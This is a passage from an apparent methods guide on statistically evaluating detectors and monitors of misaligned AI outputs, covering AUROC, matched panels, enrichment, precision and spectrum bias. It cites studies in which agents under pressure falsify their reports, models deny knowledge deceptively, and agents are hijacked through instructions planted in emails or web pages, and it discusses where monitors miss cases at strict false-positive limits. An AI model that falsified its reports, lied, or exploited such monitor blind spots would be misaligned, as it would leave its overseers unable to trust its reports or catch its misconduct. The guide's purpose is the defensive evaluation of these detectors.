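adjusted AUROC = ∫ AUROC(x) dH(x),

where AUROC(x) is the value among people with covariate x, and H is the distribution of x among people with the disease. If the covariate is the prompt, the integral becomes a sum and each prompt's weight is its share of the cases. The adjusted AUROC is therefore the within-prompt AUROC weighted by mⱼ.

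The covariate-adjusted AUC is easy to compute for a matched panel. For each case, the auditor finds the fraction of controls from the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as one half, and averages these fractions over all cases. Covariates such as age take more work because few patients have exactly the same value, so statisticians model how the test result changes with age. *ROCnReg* (Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio, 2020) provides software that estimates the pooled, covariate-specific and covariate-adjusted ROC curves.

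The two kinds of curve also describe different ways of using a detector. Each point on the pooled curve comes from applying one threshold to all answers, whereas each point on the adjusted curve comes from setting a separate threshold for every covariate value so that the false positive rate is the same throughout. In an audit, the adjusted curve corresponds to flagging an answer if it scores higher than, say, 95% of aligned answers to the same prompt. A monitor that applies one threshold to all prompts may do much worse than the within-prompt AUROC suggests. In the example with 200 prompts, it would flag many aligned answers to prompts with high offsets and miss many misaligned answers to prompts with low ones.

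According to *A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves* (Fanjul-Hevia, Pardo-Fernández and González-Manteiga, 2024), the pooled and adjusted curves are identical if the test results of healthy people don't depend on the covariate, even if the test is more accurate at some covariate values than at others. An auditor can check whether this condition holds by comparing the scores of aligned answers across prompts. If the scores have about the same distribution for every prompt, the pooled AUROC will be close to the case-weighted within-prompt AUROC. The paper also proposes a formal test of whether the two curves differ, but the test uses regression on a numerical covariate, so an auditor would have to adapt it to prompts.

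### Yes-or-no verdicts on matched pairs

Some detectors give only a verdict, especially language models asked whether an answer is misaligned. Research on medical records shows what matched pairs can reveal about such detectors. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) asked 15 open-weight language models whether clinical notes contained an error. The notes came from four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese, whose creators had inserted the errors. Each pair consisted of a note with an error and its correct version, which typically differed by one sentence. The models saw one note at a time.

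Many models had moderate F1 scores, and the highest was 0.80. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, can be misleading. If half the notes contain errors, a model that reports an error in every note has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it can't distinguish notes with errors from notes without them.

Zhang and Beheshti therefore counted the pairs in which a model judged both notes correctly. Flipping a coin for each note would get both right in 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models scored below that. Google's Gemma 3-4B did worst, at 4.6%. It found 94.2% of the errors but passed only 7.2% of the correct notes. On one of the English test sets, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest rates of fully correct pairs.

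Falling below 25% doesn't mean that a model is worse than guessing, though. A coin gets both notes wrong in 25% of pairs as well, whereas a model usually gives two nearly identical notes the same verdict. Such pairs count as ties in an AUROC. With one case and one control per pair, the within-pair AUROC is

½ + ½ × (fraction of pairs with both right − fraction with both wrong),

which also equals the average of sensitivity and the fraction of correct notes passed (specificity). Llama 3.1-70B had both notes right in 20.0% of pairs, below the coin's 25%. Its sensitivity of 63.6% and specificity of 51.4% imply that it had both wrong in only about 5%. Its AUROC was therefore about 0.575, which is poor but better than chance. For Gemma 3-4B the same calculation gives 0.51.

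These values are approximate because some notes belonged to no pair and others to several. They still show that the study's headline result combines two problems. Most models were weak at telling the notes apart, and many were also heavily biased towards one verdict. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, already showed the weakness, ranging from 0.45 to 0.71 across all runs. The count of fully correct pairs shows how often the detector would both flag the bad note and clear the good one, which a user of the verdicts also needs to know.

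The models' explanations suggest a reason for the many tied verdicts. On the same English test set, Zhang and Beheshti looked at pairs in which a model had reported an error in both notes. In 38% of these pairs, on average, the model had cited the relevant sentence both where it was wrong and where it was correct. The models had often found where an error was plausible but couldn't judge whether there was one. A detector of misaligned answers could fail in the same way, by reacting to a risky subject that both answers share.

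Auditors of sampled outputs don't have pairs that differ by only one sentence. Two answers to the same prompt can also differ in length, tone or format, and matching on the prompt doesn't control for those differences.

### What matching costs

A prompt can enter a matched panel only if it yields both a case and a control. If misaligned answers are rare, most prompts don't. If the auditor samples 32 answers per prompt, a prompt with a misalignment rate of 20% yields at least one of each kind 99.9% of the time, compared with 27.5% for a prompt with a rate of 1% and 3.2% for one with a rate of 0.1%. If half of the auditor's prompts had a rate of 20% and half a rate of 1%, about 78% of the prompts in the panel would have the higher rate. The panel also excludes prompts that always draw misaligned answers, which may be the most important ones.

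The within-prompt AUROC describes only the prompts that remain. If the detector works equally well on all prompts, losing some of them makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The auditor can't check how well the detector works within the missing prompts, because each has only one kind of answer. A report of a matched panel should therefore state how many prompts and cases dropped out, and whether those prompts yielded only aligned or only misaligned answers.

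Matching on similar prompts instead of identical ones can keep some cases that would otherwise be dropped, but many may still have no match. Ni and colleagues had only one answer per question, so they couldn't compare two answers to the same question. For each failure, they looked for up to ten similar questions that Llama 3.3 had answered without that failure, with a limit on how different the questions could be. Only 66 of the 273 omissions and 61 of the 134 hallucinations (answers containing incorrect or fabricated clinical content) had even one match.

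A looser match keeps more cases but leaves differences between the prompts. In another analysis, Ni and colleagues matched questions on the user's background, the topic and the tone, and obtained 135 pairs for omissions. The questions that led to omissions were still longer, averaging 21.6 words compared with 12.9. This difference was useful to them because they were studying which features of a question lead to failure, but it would be a problem in an audit, where a detector that only counted the words in the prompt would probably score above 0.50.

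Matching also removes information that a detector could properly use. This is a form of what epidemiologists call overmatching, where matching on a factor too closely tied to what is being studied hides part of the association they wanted to measure. In a panel with one control per case from the same prompt, half the outputs from each prompt are cases, so the panel contains no evidence about which prompts are riskier. An auditor who needs to know how much the prompt contributes can add a second set of controls, drawn at random from the whole pool with known sampling fractions.

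### When a detector may use the prompt

Whether a detector should get credit for recognising the prompt depends on its job. Suppose reviewers can read only half of the 2,000 answers to prompts A and B. The detector that recognises only the prompt would send them the 1,000 answers to A, which include 200 of the 210 misaligned ones. If the two prompts are as common in use as in the sample, this saves reviewers work, and the pooled AUROC of 0.75 reflects that saving. But a simple list of risky prompts would do just as well and cost less to run, so the auditor should compare the detector with such a list.

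The same detector would be useless for choosing the safest of several answers to one prompt, or in a system that blocks suspect answers and asks the model to try again. Every new answer to A would also score 0.8, so the system would block the 80% that are aligned along with the rest. For both uses, only the within-prompt AUROC is relevant. It is also the better guide to whether a detector has found a sign of misalignment in the answer or in the model's processing of it.

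Some detectors use only the prompt. In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) built one that uses 10 to 50 features of the model's internal activations to predict whether a response will be misaligned before the model writes it. They trained it on 100 queries, selected so that half had drawn aligned responses and half misaligned ones, and tested it on another 100 with the same balance. It was 75% accurate on the test queries with 10 features and 80% accurate with 50.

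Balancing outcomes across queries is different from matching cases and controls within a query. If the detector reads only the query, it gives every response to that query the same score, so its within-prompt AUROC is 0.50 by construction. An accuracy of 80% would then mean that it is fairly good at recognising queries that tend to produce misaligned responses, but not that it can recognise a misaligned response. Recognising those queries could still be valuable, because a system could refuse them or send them to a safer model before any harm occurs.

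If the prompt does count, the result depends on the mix of prompts. Changing the mix can even change which of two detectors looks better. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an example with three groups of inputs. Detector 1 ranks cases perfectly within each group, but its scores differ so much between groups that every output in one group scores above every output in the next. Detector 2 has an AUROC of 0.71 in every group. Detector 1 has the higher pooled AUROC on any single group and on any mix of two, but on an equal mix of all three its pooled AUROC falls to 0.67, below detector 2's.

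They then looked for such reversals in published data, using 11,019 answers from one language model to questions from four benchmarks. They compared 35 methods of estimating the model's uncertainty, each used to detect wrong answers, and split the data in two to check their findings. In the second half, one method beat the other on all four benchmarks in 239 of the 595 pairs of methods. For 66 of these pairs, some mix of the four benchmarks reversed the order.

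Those 66 reversals show that the problem can occur with real scores, but not that it is common in practice. The researchers had searched for these mixes, which needn't resemble any actual use. Many reversals also depended on how the researchers defined a correct answer. Of 62 found in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three definitions they tried. In a separate test on image classifiers, with four types of image corruption as the groups, 15 of 18 comparisons had the same winner for every type, and all 15 kept that winner under every possible mix.

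*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) avoids the issue by reporting the unweighted average over the four parts of its benchmark, because pooling can reverse the order of two methods. Movahhedrad and colleagues regard such an average as a different measure, suitable when a detector will rank outputs only within each group. They argue that if one score has to rank outputs from all groups together, the pooled AUROC is the right measure and the auditor should state the range of group mixes for which the result holds.

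A compromise is to give the scores the same distribution in every group, for instance by replacing each score with its rank within its group. This removed all 66 reversals. But it can discard useful information, because a group in which a third of the outputs are misaligned then scores no higher overall than one in which almost none are. The adjustment also requires a batch of scores from each group, which an auditor has for a fixed list of prompts but a monitor doesn't have for a prompt that a user has just written.

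## What a larger share of cases changes, and what it leaves alone

Cases make up 20% of the panel (40 of 200 outputs), but 0.4% of the 10,000 answers it was built from. This enrichment makes a detector look much better on some measures than it would on ordinary outputs, but has no systematic effect on others, including the AUROC.

### Why the AUROC doesn't depend on the case share

Sensitivity uses only the cases and the false positive rate only the controls, so the case share can't affect either.

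The AUROC involves both groups, but it compares them one pair at a time. For a panel with m cases and n controls it is

(1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ h(Sᵢ⁺, Sⱼ⁻),

where Sᵢ⁺ is the score of case i, Sⱼ⁻ is that of control j, and h is the 1, ½ or 0 points that the pair earns. Suppose the auditor draws the cases at random from all the cases in the pool and, separately, draws the controls at random from all the controls. Every pair then earns the same number of points in expectation, which is by definition the AUROC of the pool. The average of mn terms with this expectation has the same expectation, whatever m and n are. Pairs that share a case are correlated, but that doesn't affect the expectation of their sum. The case share, m/(m + n), never enters the calculation. The AUROC of any one panel will still differ from the pool's by chance.

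The proof needs the two separate draws and one condition. Within each class, an output's chance of selection must not depend on its score:

P(selected | label, score) = P(selected | label).

The chance of selection may differ between cases and controls, which is what enrichment means. Taking every case and a simple random sample of the controls satisfies the condition. Picking the most blatant cases breaks it, and so does drawing controls only from the prompts that produced the cases, if scores vary with the prompt.

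If the auditor replaces each of the four controls in the first example with 100 copies, there are 3 cases and 400 controls. The 1,200 case-control pairs score 950 points in total, so the AUROC is still 0.79. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector still flags two of the three cases and a quarter of the controls. But it now flags 100 controls instead of one, so its precision drops from 67% to 2%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) started with 100 simulated positives and 100 negatives, then repeated each negative 99 times. The ROC curves before and after coincided.

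Medical writers sometimes state a stronger condition than a randomly enriched panel needs. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, for example, says that the invariance of sensitivity and specificity assumes that nothing except disease status affects the test result. In a randomly enriched panel, the prompt, length and tone of an answer can all affect its score without changing sensitivity or specificity, because random selection preserves the mix of prompts, lengths and tones within each class, apart from chance variation.

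The stronger condition matters when the case share changes in the world instead of in the sample. Suppose misaligned answers become more common because users start asking more questions about money. The cases then include more financial advice, and a detector that recognises bad financial advice poorly loses sensitivity. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on ROC curves when the subclasses within a class can change in frequency at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the warning applies mainly to one of two general types of problem, and that the curves can be expected to hold in real examples of the other. Their dispute doesn't affect a random draw from one pool, but it matters to an auditor who wants to apply the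 pool's results to next month's outputs.

### Precision and accuracy

Precision does depend on the case share. If p is the share of cases,

precision = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate].

Consider a detector that flags 80% of cases and 5% of controls. The table applies it to 100,000 outputs at three case shares.

| Case share | Cases flagged | Controls flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
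|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 94.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

In the half-and-half panel, someone who reads the flagged outputs finds about 16 cases for every false alarm. When cases make up 0.1% of the outputs, the reader finds about 62 false alarms for every case.

Accuracy, the fraction of all outputs that the detector classifies correctly, rises even as precision falls sharply. At low case shares, nearly all outputs are controls, so accuracy approaches 95%, the fraction of controls that the detector correctly passes. In the bottom two rows, a program that never flags anything would be more accurate. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight, avoids this problem. But it is 87.5% in every row, so it doesn't show that a growing share of flags are false alarms. *Development and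 evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers a competition to detect early cancer in a condition of the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate a detector's usefulness for this reason.

Bayes' rule is easier to apply in terms of odds, the number of cases per control:

odds that a flagged output is a case = odds before flagging × (sensitivity / false positive rate).

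The last factor is the likelihood ratio, here 0.80/0.05 = 16. A flag multiplies the odds that an output is misaligned by this ratio. In the half-and-half panel, the odds rise from 1:1 to 16:1. At a 1% share, they start much lower and rise from 1:99 to 16:99, which is a probability of 14%.

For at least half the flagged outputs to be cases, the detector's likelihood ratio must be at least 99 when cases make up 1% of outputs, and at least 999 when they make up 0.1%. At 80% sensitivity, the false positive rate can then be no higher than 0.81% and 0.08% respectively.

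An auditor should therefore not report the precision measured on an enriched panel as if it applied to ordinary outputs. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* similarly advises eye researchers who use one control per case to combine the study's sensitivity and specificity with the true prevalence. In an audit, the true prevalence is the natural case share, which must be estimated separately.

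Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how the share of hijacked runs affects a detector's precision. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. One of their detectors used the names of the tools an agent had called and simple features of its behaviour, such as the length of the run. Its AUROC was 0.879 on a test set of 831 hijacked runs and 825 others. At a threshold fixed on the training data, it flagged 77.1% of the hijacked runs and 19.2% of the others, so its precision there was about 80%. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

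The study also covered eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Varying it takes no new data, since the formula for precision needs only the two rates and a value of p. Discarding cases until the panel has the desired share is worse because it wastes the scarcest outputs. An earlier version of the study discarded cases, and for the detector above, the confidence interval at a 2% share was 2.46 times as wide as with the formula.

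### The precision-recall curve

When cases are rare, some researchers replace the ROC curve with the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) for every threshold. A common summary of this curve is average precision, which multiplies the precision at each threshold by the sensitivity gained there and sums the results. Unlike the AUROC, average precision depends on the share of flagged outputs that are false alarms, so it changes with the case share.

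*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two simulated cohorts with the same 100 positive cases and the same distribution of scores within each class. One has 100 negatives and the other 1,900. At a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%, precision is 94.4% in the first cohort and 47.2% in the second. Average precision falls from 0.918 to 0.463.

The average precision of a random detector also changes, since it roughly equals the case share, while its AUROC is 0.5 at any share. An average precision of 0.40 would be worse than guessing in a panel where half the outputs are cases, but excellent where only 0.1% are. Average precisions from panels with different case shares therefore can't be compared directly.

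To compare average precision between panels with different case shares, an auditor can calculate the precision at every threshold for a common share, then average as usual. Abbasi and colleagues did this for their tool-and-behaviour detector and got an average precision of 0.523 at a share of 10%, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. Random scoring would give about 0.102, 0.022 and 0.011. The detector's AUROC is 0.879 at all three shares.

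Average precision isn't automatically the better measure, even at the right case share. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the widespread belief that the area under the precision-recall curve is superior whenever one class is rare. They show that using it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. An audit that uses it could therefore favour a detector that improves on a few prompts known to be risky over one that improves elsewhere.

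### Predicted probabilities

A detector that outputs probabilities is calibrated if, among outputs it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% are cases. A detector fitted to an enriched panel can be calibrated on the panel and still give probabilities that are far too high for ordinary outputs.

A logistic model, for example, calculates the log odds of being a case as an intercept plus a weighted sum of features, such as a model's activations. Enrichment multiplies every output's odds of being a case by the same factor, the sampling fraction for cases divided by the sampling fraction for controls. This adds a constant to the log odds, so only the intercept changes.

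King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the correction. If p is the natural case share, q the share in the panel and a the fitted intercept,

corrected intercept = a − ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (q/(1 − q)) ].

The fitted weights of the features need no correction in large samples. King and Zeng wrote about rare political events such as war, which accounted for only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations (0.34%) in their data on pairs of countries since the Second World War. They recommend keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the rest, which they estimate can save up to 99% of the variable costs of collecting data. They require each class to be either included in full or sampled at random, as the proof for the AUROC does.

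In the panel of 40 cases and 160 controls, p is 0.004 and q is 0.2, so the expression in square brackets is 249 × 0.25 = 62.25 and its logarithm is 4.13. The sampling fractions give the same factor, because the auditor took all the cases and 160 of the 9,960 other answers, and 9,960/160 is 62.25. To convert a predicted probability, the auditor divides its odds by 62.25.

| Probability on the panel | Odds on the panel | Odds in the pool | Probability in the pool |
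|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.145 | 12.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.59 | 61.4% |

The correction keeps the outputs in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. But it matters whenever someone acts on the probability. *Decision curve analysis revisited* adapts a method for weighing the benefits and harms of treatment so that it works with case-control data, and it requires the corrected probability for this reason. If an auditor wants people to read every answer with at least a 10% chance of being misaligned, the cut-off on the panel's scale should be about 87%. A cut-off of 10% on that scale would send them answers with less than a 0.2% chance of being misaligned.

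The auditor can also correct the fit itself by weighting each case by p/q, here 0.02, and each control by (1 − p)/(1 − q), here 1.245. According to King and Zeng, weighting can do better in large samples if the logistic model has the wrong form, but is slightly less efficient if the model is right. Weighting severely biases the usual standard errors, so an auditor who uses it needs King and Zeng's corrected ones.

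### Low false positive rates

The AUROC can be valid for ordinary outputs and still be a poor measure of whether a detector is usable. It is the average sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. When cases are rare, only very low false positive rates matter in practice, and rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

Two hypothetical detectors show how misleading AUROC can be. Detector A scores 1% of controls above every case and the rest below every case, so its AUROC is 0.99. Detector B scores half of the cases above every control and can't distinguish the other half from controls, so its AUROC is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. In 100,000 outputs with 100 cases, A raises 999 false alarms before it flags its first case, while B finds 50 cases with no false alarms.

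Precision can't be calculated from AUROC and the case share alone, because different thresholds, or different tools with the same AUROC, can give different precisions. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which studies tools for predicting violence by released defendants, gives approximate precisions of 70%, 25% and 10% for a tool with an AUROC of 0.70 at base rates of 50%, 10% and 3%. These correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.3, 3.0 and 3.6, so they can't all come from the same threshold.

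In *AgentDecept*, an AI auditing study, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put agents under pressure during everyday tasks, for instance with a notice that threatened their future use. A language model then checked the agents' reports against the record of what they had done. To test detectors, the researchers replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini models through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts, had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with falsification and 295 without.

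| Permitted false positives per neutral turn | Falsifying runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

A detector that combined this probe with two others, for concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of deceptive runs at 2%.

Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run but false positives per turn, so the two percentages in each row have different units. Runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a limit of 2% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28% of honest runs of that length. The reported AUROC of 0.979 suggests that the true figure was lower, because a detector that catches only 56.8% of cases at a 28% false positive rate can have an AUROC of at most 0.88. If the reported AUROC comes from the same run-level scores, the false alarms must have been concentrated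 in fewer than 5% of the honest runs. That would still be far too many to review if falsification were as rare as 0.1%.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found the same gap for detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Their cases were therefore attacks, not misaligned outputs. They tested four detectors, which read a model's internal signals, on four language models and twelve families of attack, and set thresholds using harmless prompts from real users. A detector called MTK, run on Llama-3-8B, had the highest AUROC averaged over the families, 0.962. It caught 74.2% of attacks when the threshold allowed 5% false positives, but only 17.4% when it allowed 1%.

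A simple linear probe on the same language model had a lower AUROC, 0.938, but caught 41.6% of attacks at the stricter 1% budget, and no other internal detector did better there. Someone choosing between the two by AUROC would have picked the one that caught fewer than half as many attacks at that budget.

A false positive budget holds only for the kind of prompts used to set the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to allow 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts in one collection of real conversations exceeded it, depending on the language model. They set the threshold using only 200 prompts, but they estimate that sampling error could explain rates only up to about 9%. When cases are rare, tripling the false positive rate cuts precision to about a third. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the share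 of each attack family caught at a strict false positive rate, with the AUROC as a complementary measure of ranking.

Two detectors with almost the same AUROC can also produce very different numbers of false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues ran an existing monitor on recorded agent runs, once with Llama 3.3 70B and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the monitor's model. The AUROCs were 0.930 and 0.934. The monitor flags a run if any step looks suspicious. Under that rule, the Llama version caught 90.0% of compromised runs and flagged 17.3% of benign ones, while the Sonnet version caught 88.3% and flagged 3.8%. At an attack rate of 2%, their precisions would be about 10% and 32%.

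Measuring a very low false positive rate requires many controls. With 160 controls, a single false positive gives a rate of 0.6%. If the detector flags none of them, the 95% upper limit on the rate is still 1.9%. To show that the rate is below the 0.08% calculated above, an auditor would need about 3,700 controls without a false positive. At $5 per audit score, scoring them would cost about $18,700, compared with $1,620 for the whole panel. Four controls per case may be enough to estimate an AUROC, but not to show that a detector is suitable for finding very rare outputs.

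### Why some researchers prefer the AUROC

Researchers may want to know whether a model's activations contain any information about deception, rather than whether a detector is ready for use. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) chose AUROC as their main measure in *Beyond Liars' Bench* for this reason. They trained several kinds of probe to detect lies and compared layers of the network, types of lie and ways of representing the activations. They acknowledge that a deployed lie detector would need strict limits on false positives, and leave that to future work.

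Their results show why a measure tied to one threshold would have been a poor choice. They also reported recall at the default threshold of 0.5, and on one set of multiple-choice questions, a probe had a recall of 0.00 but an AUROC of 0.62. It flagged essentially none of the lies, although it scored them above honest answers somewhat more often than not. The recall was so low because the threshold was badly placed, and an auditor could move it.

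In another set, models falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A logistic probe on an early layer had an AUROC of 0.14, so it ranked honest answers above lies in about 86% of pairs. The direction it had learned was systematically reversed for this kind of lie. From its recall of 0.01 alone, one could not tell this reversal from a probe that had found nothing. Moustafa and colleagues note that the original benchmark also reported AUROCs far below 0.5 on these questions.

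The AUROC can also show that information is present when a particular detector fails to use it. In a third set, models that knew a user's gender denied knowing it. The researchers then asked the models whether their last response had been deceptive, and recorded their activations. A probe trained on other lies had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.29 at the two layers tested. A probe trained on half of this set and tested on the other half scored 1.00 at both. The activations therefore distinguished the two groups, but not in the way the first probe had learned.

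*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual conditions in reinforcement learning, likewise uses the AUROC as its main measure and the area under the precision-recall curve as a secondary one, because the AUROC depends only on ranking and stays at 0.5 for an uninformative detector regardless of the case share. The same reasons apply to an auditor who has an enriched panel and no estimate of the natural case share. The auditor can also report sensitivity at a few low false positive rates, since random enrichment doesn't change those values either.

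## How the choice of cases and controls inflates separability

Random enrichment leaves the AUROC unchanged because it preserves the mix of outputs within each class. But auditors rarely select at random within each class. They collect the misaligned outputs that are easiest to find and often compare them with clearly benign ones, which leaves out many of the pairs a detector is likely to rank incorrectly. A panel built this way overstates separability, even if it contains many cases and controls.

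### The AUROC as a weighted average

Suppose there are several subtypes of case and several of control. Let uᵢ be the share of subtype i among the cases, vⱼ the share of subtype j among the controls, and Aᵢⱼ the AUROC for cases of subtype i against controls of subtype j. A randomly drawn pair combines subtypes i and j with probability uᵢvⱼ, so

AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ vⱼ Aᵢⱼ.

The formula contains the mix within each class but not the number of cases or controls.

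Suppose a model gives financial advice. Of its misaligned answers, 20% are blatant, such as advice to start a Ponzi scheme, and 80% are subtle, such as advice that plays down a serious risk. Of its aligned answers, 90% are ordinary and 10% are borderline, such as explaining how Ponzi schemes work to a user who fears being cheated. Within each subtype, audit scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The means are 3 for blatant cases, 0.8 for subtle cases, 0 for ordinary controls and 1.5 for borderline controls. The difference between two scores has a variance of 2, so Aᵢⱼ = Φ((mean of i − mean of j)/√2).

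| Case | Control | Share of pairs | AUROC | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | Ordinary | 18% | 0.983 | 0.177 |
| Blatant | Borderline | 2% | 0.856 | 0.017 |
| Subtle | Ordinary | 72% | 0.714 | 0.514 |
| Subtle | Borderline | 8% | 0.310 | 0.025 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **0.733** |

The detector's AUROC is about 0.73 on the natural mix of cases and controls, but 0.98 on a panel of blatant cases and ordinary controls, even though it gives each output the same score in both. A larger panel of the same kind would only estimate 0.98 more precisely.

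Other panels from the same pool give other figures:

| Cases | Controls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant only | Ordinary only | 0.98 |
| Blatant only | Natural mix | 0.97 |
| Natural mix | Ordinary only | 0.77 |
| Natural mix | Natural mix | 0.73 |
| Subtle only | Natural mix | 0.67 |
| Natural mix | Half borderline | 0.59 |
| Natural mix | Borderline only | 0.42 |

The most extreme panels, each made of one case subtype and one control subtype, would give AUROCs of 0.31 and 0.98. An AUROC from this detector therefore means little unless the auditor also reports what the panel contains.

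A spectrum effect is a change in measured accuracy caused by a different mix of easy and hard cases or controls. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, show a large one for the cervical smear test. Some of their 1,781 women came for routine screening, and the rest came to a referral clinic because an earlier smear was abnormal. The first two rows below give the test's results in each setting, and the third gives results for a hypothetical panel with cases from the clinic and controls from screening.

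| Source of the women | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 70% | 94% | 37 |
| Referral clinic | 93% | 60% | 20 |
| Cases from the clinic, controls from screening | 93% | 94% | 208 |

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds that the test flags a case divided by the odds that it flags a control. The hypothetical panel combines the better sensitivity with the better specificity, so its odds ratio is more than five times that of either real group of women. An auditor who takes cases from incident reports and controls from ordinary logs could inflate the odds ratio in the same way.

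Elie and Coste reserve the term "spectrum bias" for differences that also change the likelihood ratios, and therefore the probability of disease after a given result. By that definition, the routinely read smear test had a spectrum bias between the two settings, because a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by about 12 in screening but by 2.3 at the clinic.

### Keeping only clear cases

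In the financial example, most of the inflation in AUROC comes from the choice of cases. With the natural mix of controls, AUROC rises by about 0.03 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of blatant cases.

Auditors have good reason to prefer clear cases, since people are less likely to dispute their labels. They might require an alignment score below 10 instead of 30, or drop every case on which two reviewers disagreed. Either rule probably removes some wrong labels, but it also removes subtle cases, and the auditor can't tell from the AUROC which change raised it.

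Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) describe the medical version of this problem in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. When researchers recruit patients and controls separately, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls tend to be the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. They cite a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times as high in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without symptoms. The factor of 14 must refer to something like an odds ratio, because an AUROC can at most double, from 0.5 to 1.

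An easy panel can still serve as a first check. But for an overall evaluation, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005) say in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* that case-control studies should closely resemble a study that tests everyone who comes in with the relevant complaint. An AUROC from blatant cases is a valid estimate for those cases, but it overstates separability when the auditor applies it to misaligned answers in general.

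Keeping only the clearest cases can also lower the AUROC, because a detector may score blatant cases lower than subtle ones. For example, a probe for concealment may give a high score to advice that hides a risk and a low score to an openly malicious answer that hides nothing. A panel of openly malicious answers would then understate how well the probe works on other cases. The effect on AUROC depends on which cases the detector scores highly, and an auditor may not know that in advance.

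### Leaving out borderline controls

Removing the borderline controls raises the AUROC in the example only from 0.73 to 0.77, since they make up a tenth of the controls. It distorts the false positive rate at a high threshold much more. At a threshold of 3, the detector flags 0.13% of ordinary controls, 6.7% of borderline ones, and 0.79% of the natural mix. A panel without borderline controls would therefore understate the number of false alarms by a factor of nearly six.

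An auditor can unintentionally remove borderline controls by discarding answers that the judge flagged but people cleared, or by leaving a gap between the cut-offs for cases and controls. The persona-subspace panel described earlier had a gap between alignment scores of 30 and 50. A gap makes the labels more reliable, but a detector in use will also have to score the answers that fall in it.

Reviewers of medical studies treat this as a serious flaw. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* covers 57 case-control studies of blood tests for Lyme disease and 18 studies that enrolled patients without separating them by diagnosis. It rates all 57 case-control studies as having a high risk of bias in patient selection because the design excludes people who are "difficult to diagnose".

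Discarding outputs that the detector can't score also inflates separability. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of coronary CT scans, where calcium deposits can make parts of an image unreadable. Counting each unreadable result as an error gave an AUROC of 0.93, whereas other ways of handling them gave 0.96 to 0.99. Auditors face the same choice when the detector is a language model that sometimes refuses to answer. The conservative rule is to count a missing score as a miss if the output is a case and as a false alarm if it is a control.

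Auditors can also include too many borderline controls. In a panel meant as a stress test, half the controls might be borderline, which would reduce the AUROC in the example to 0.59. If all the controls were borderline, it would be 0.42, and a detector that is useful on ordinary answers would look worse than guessing.

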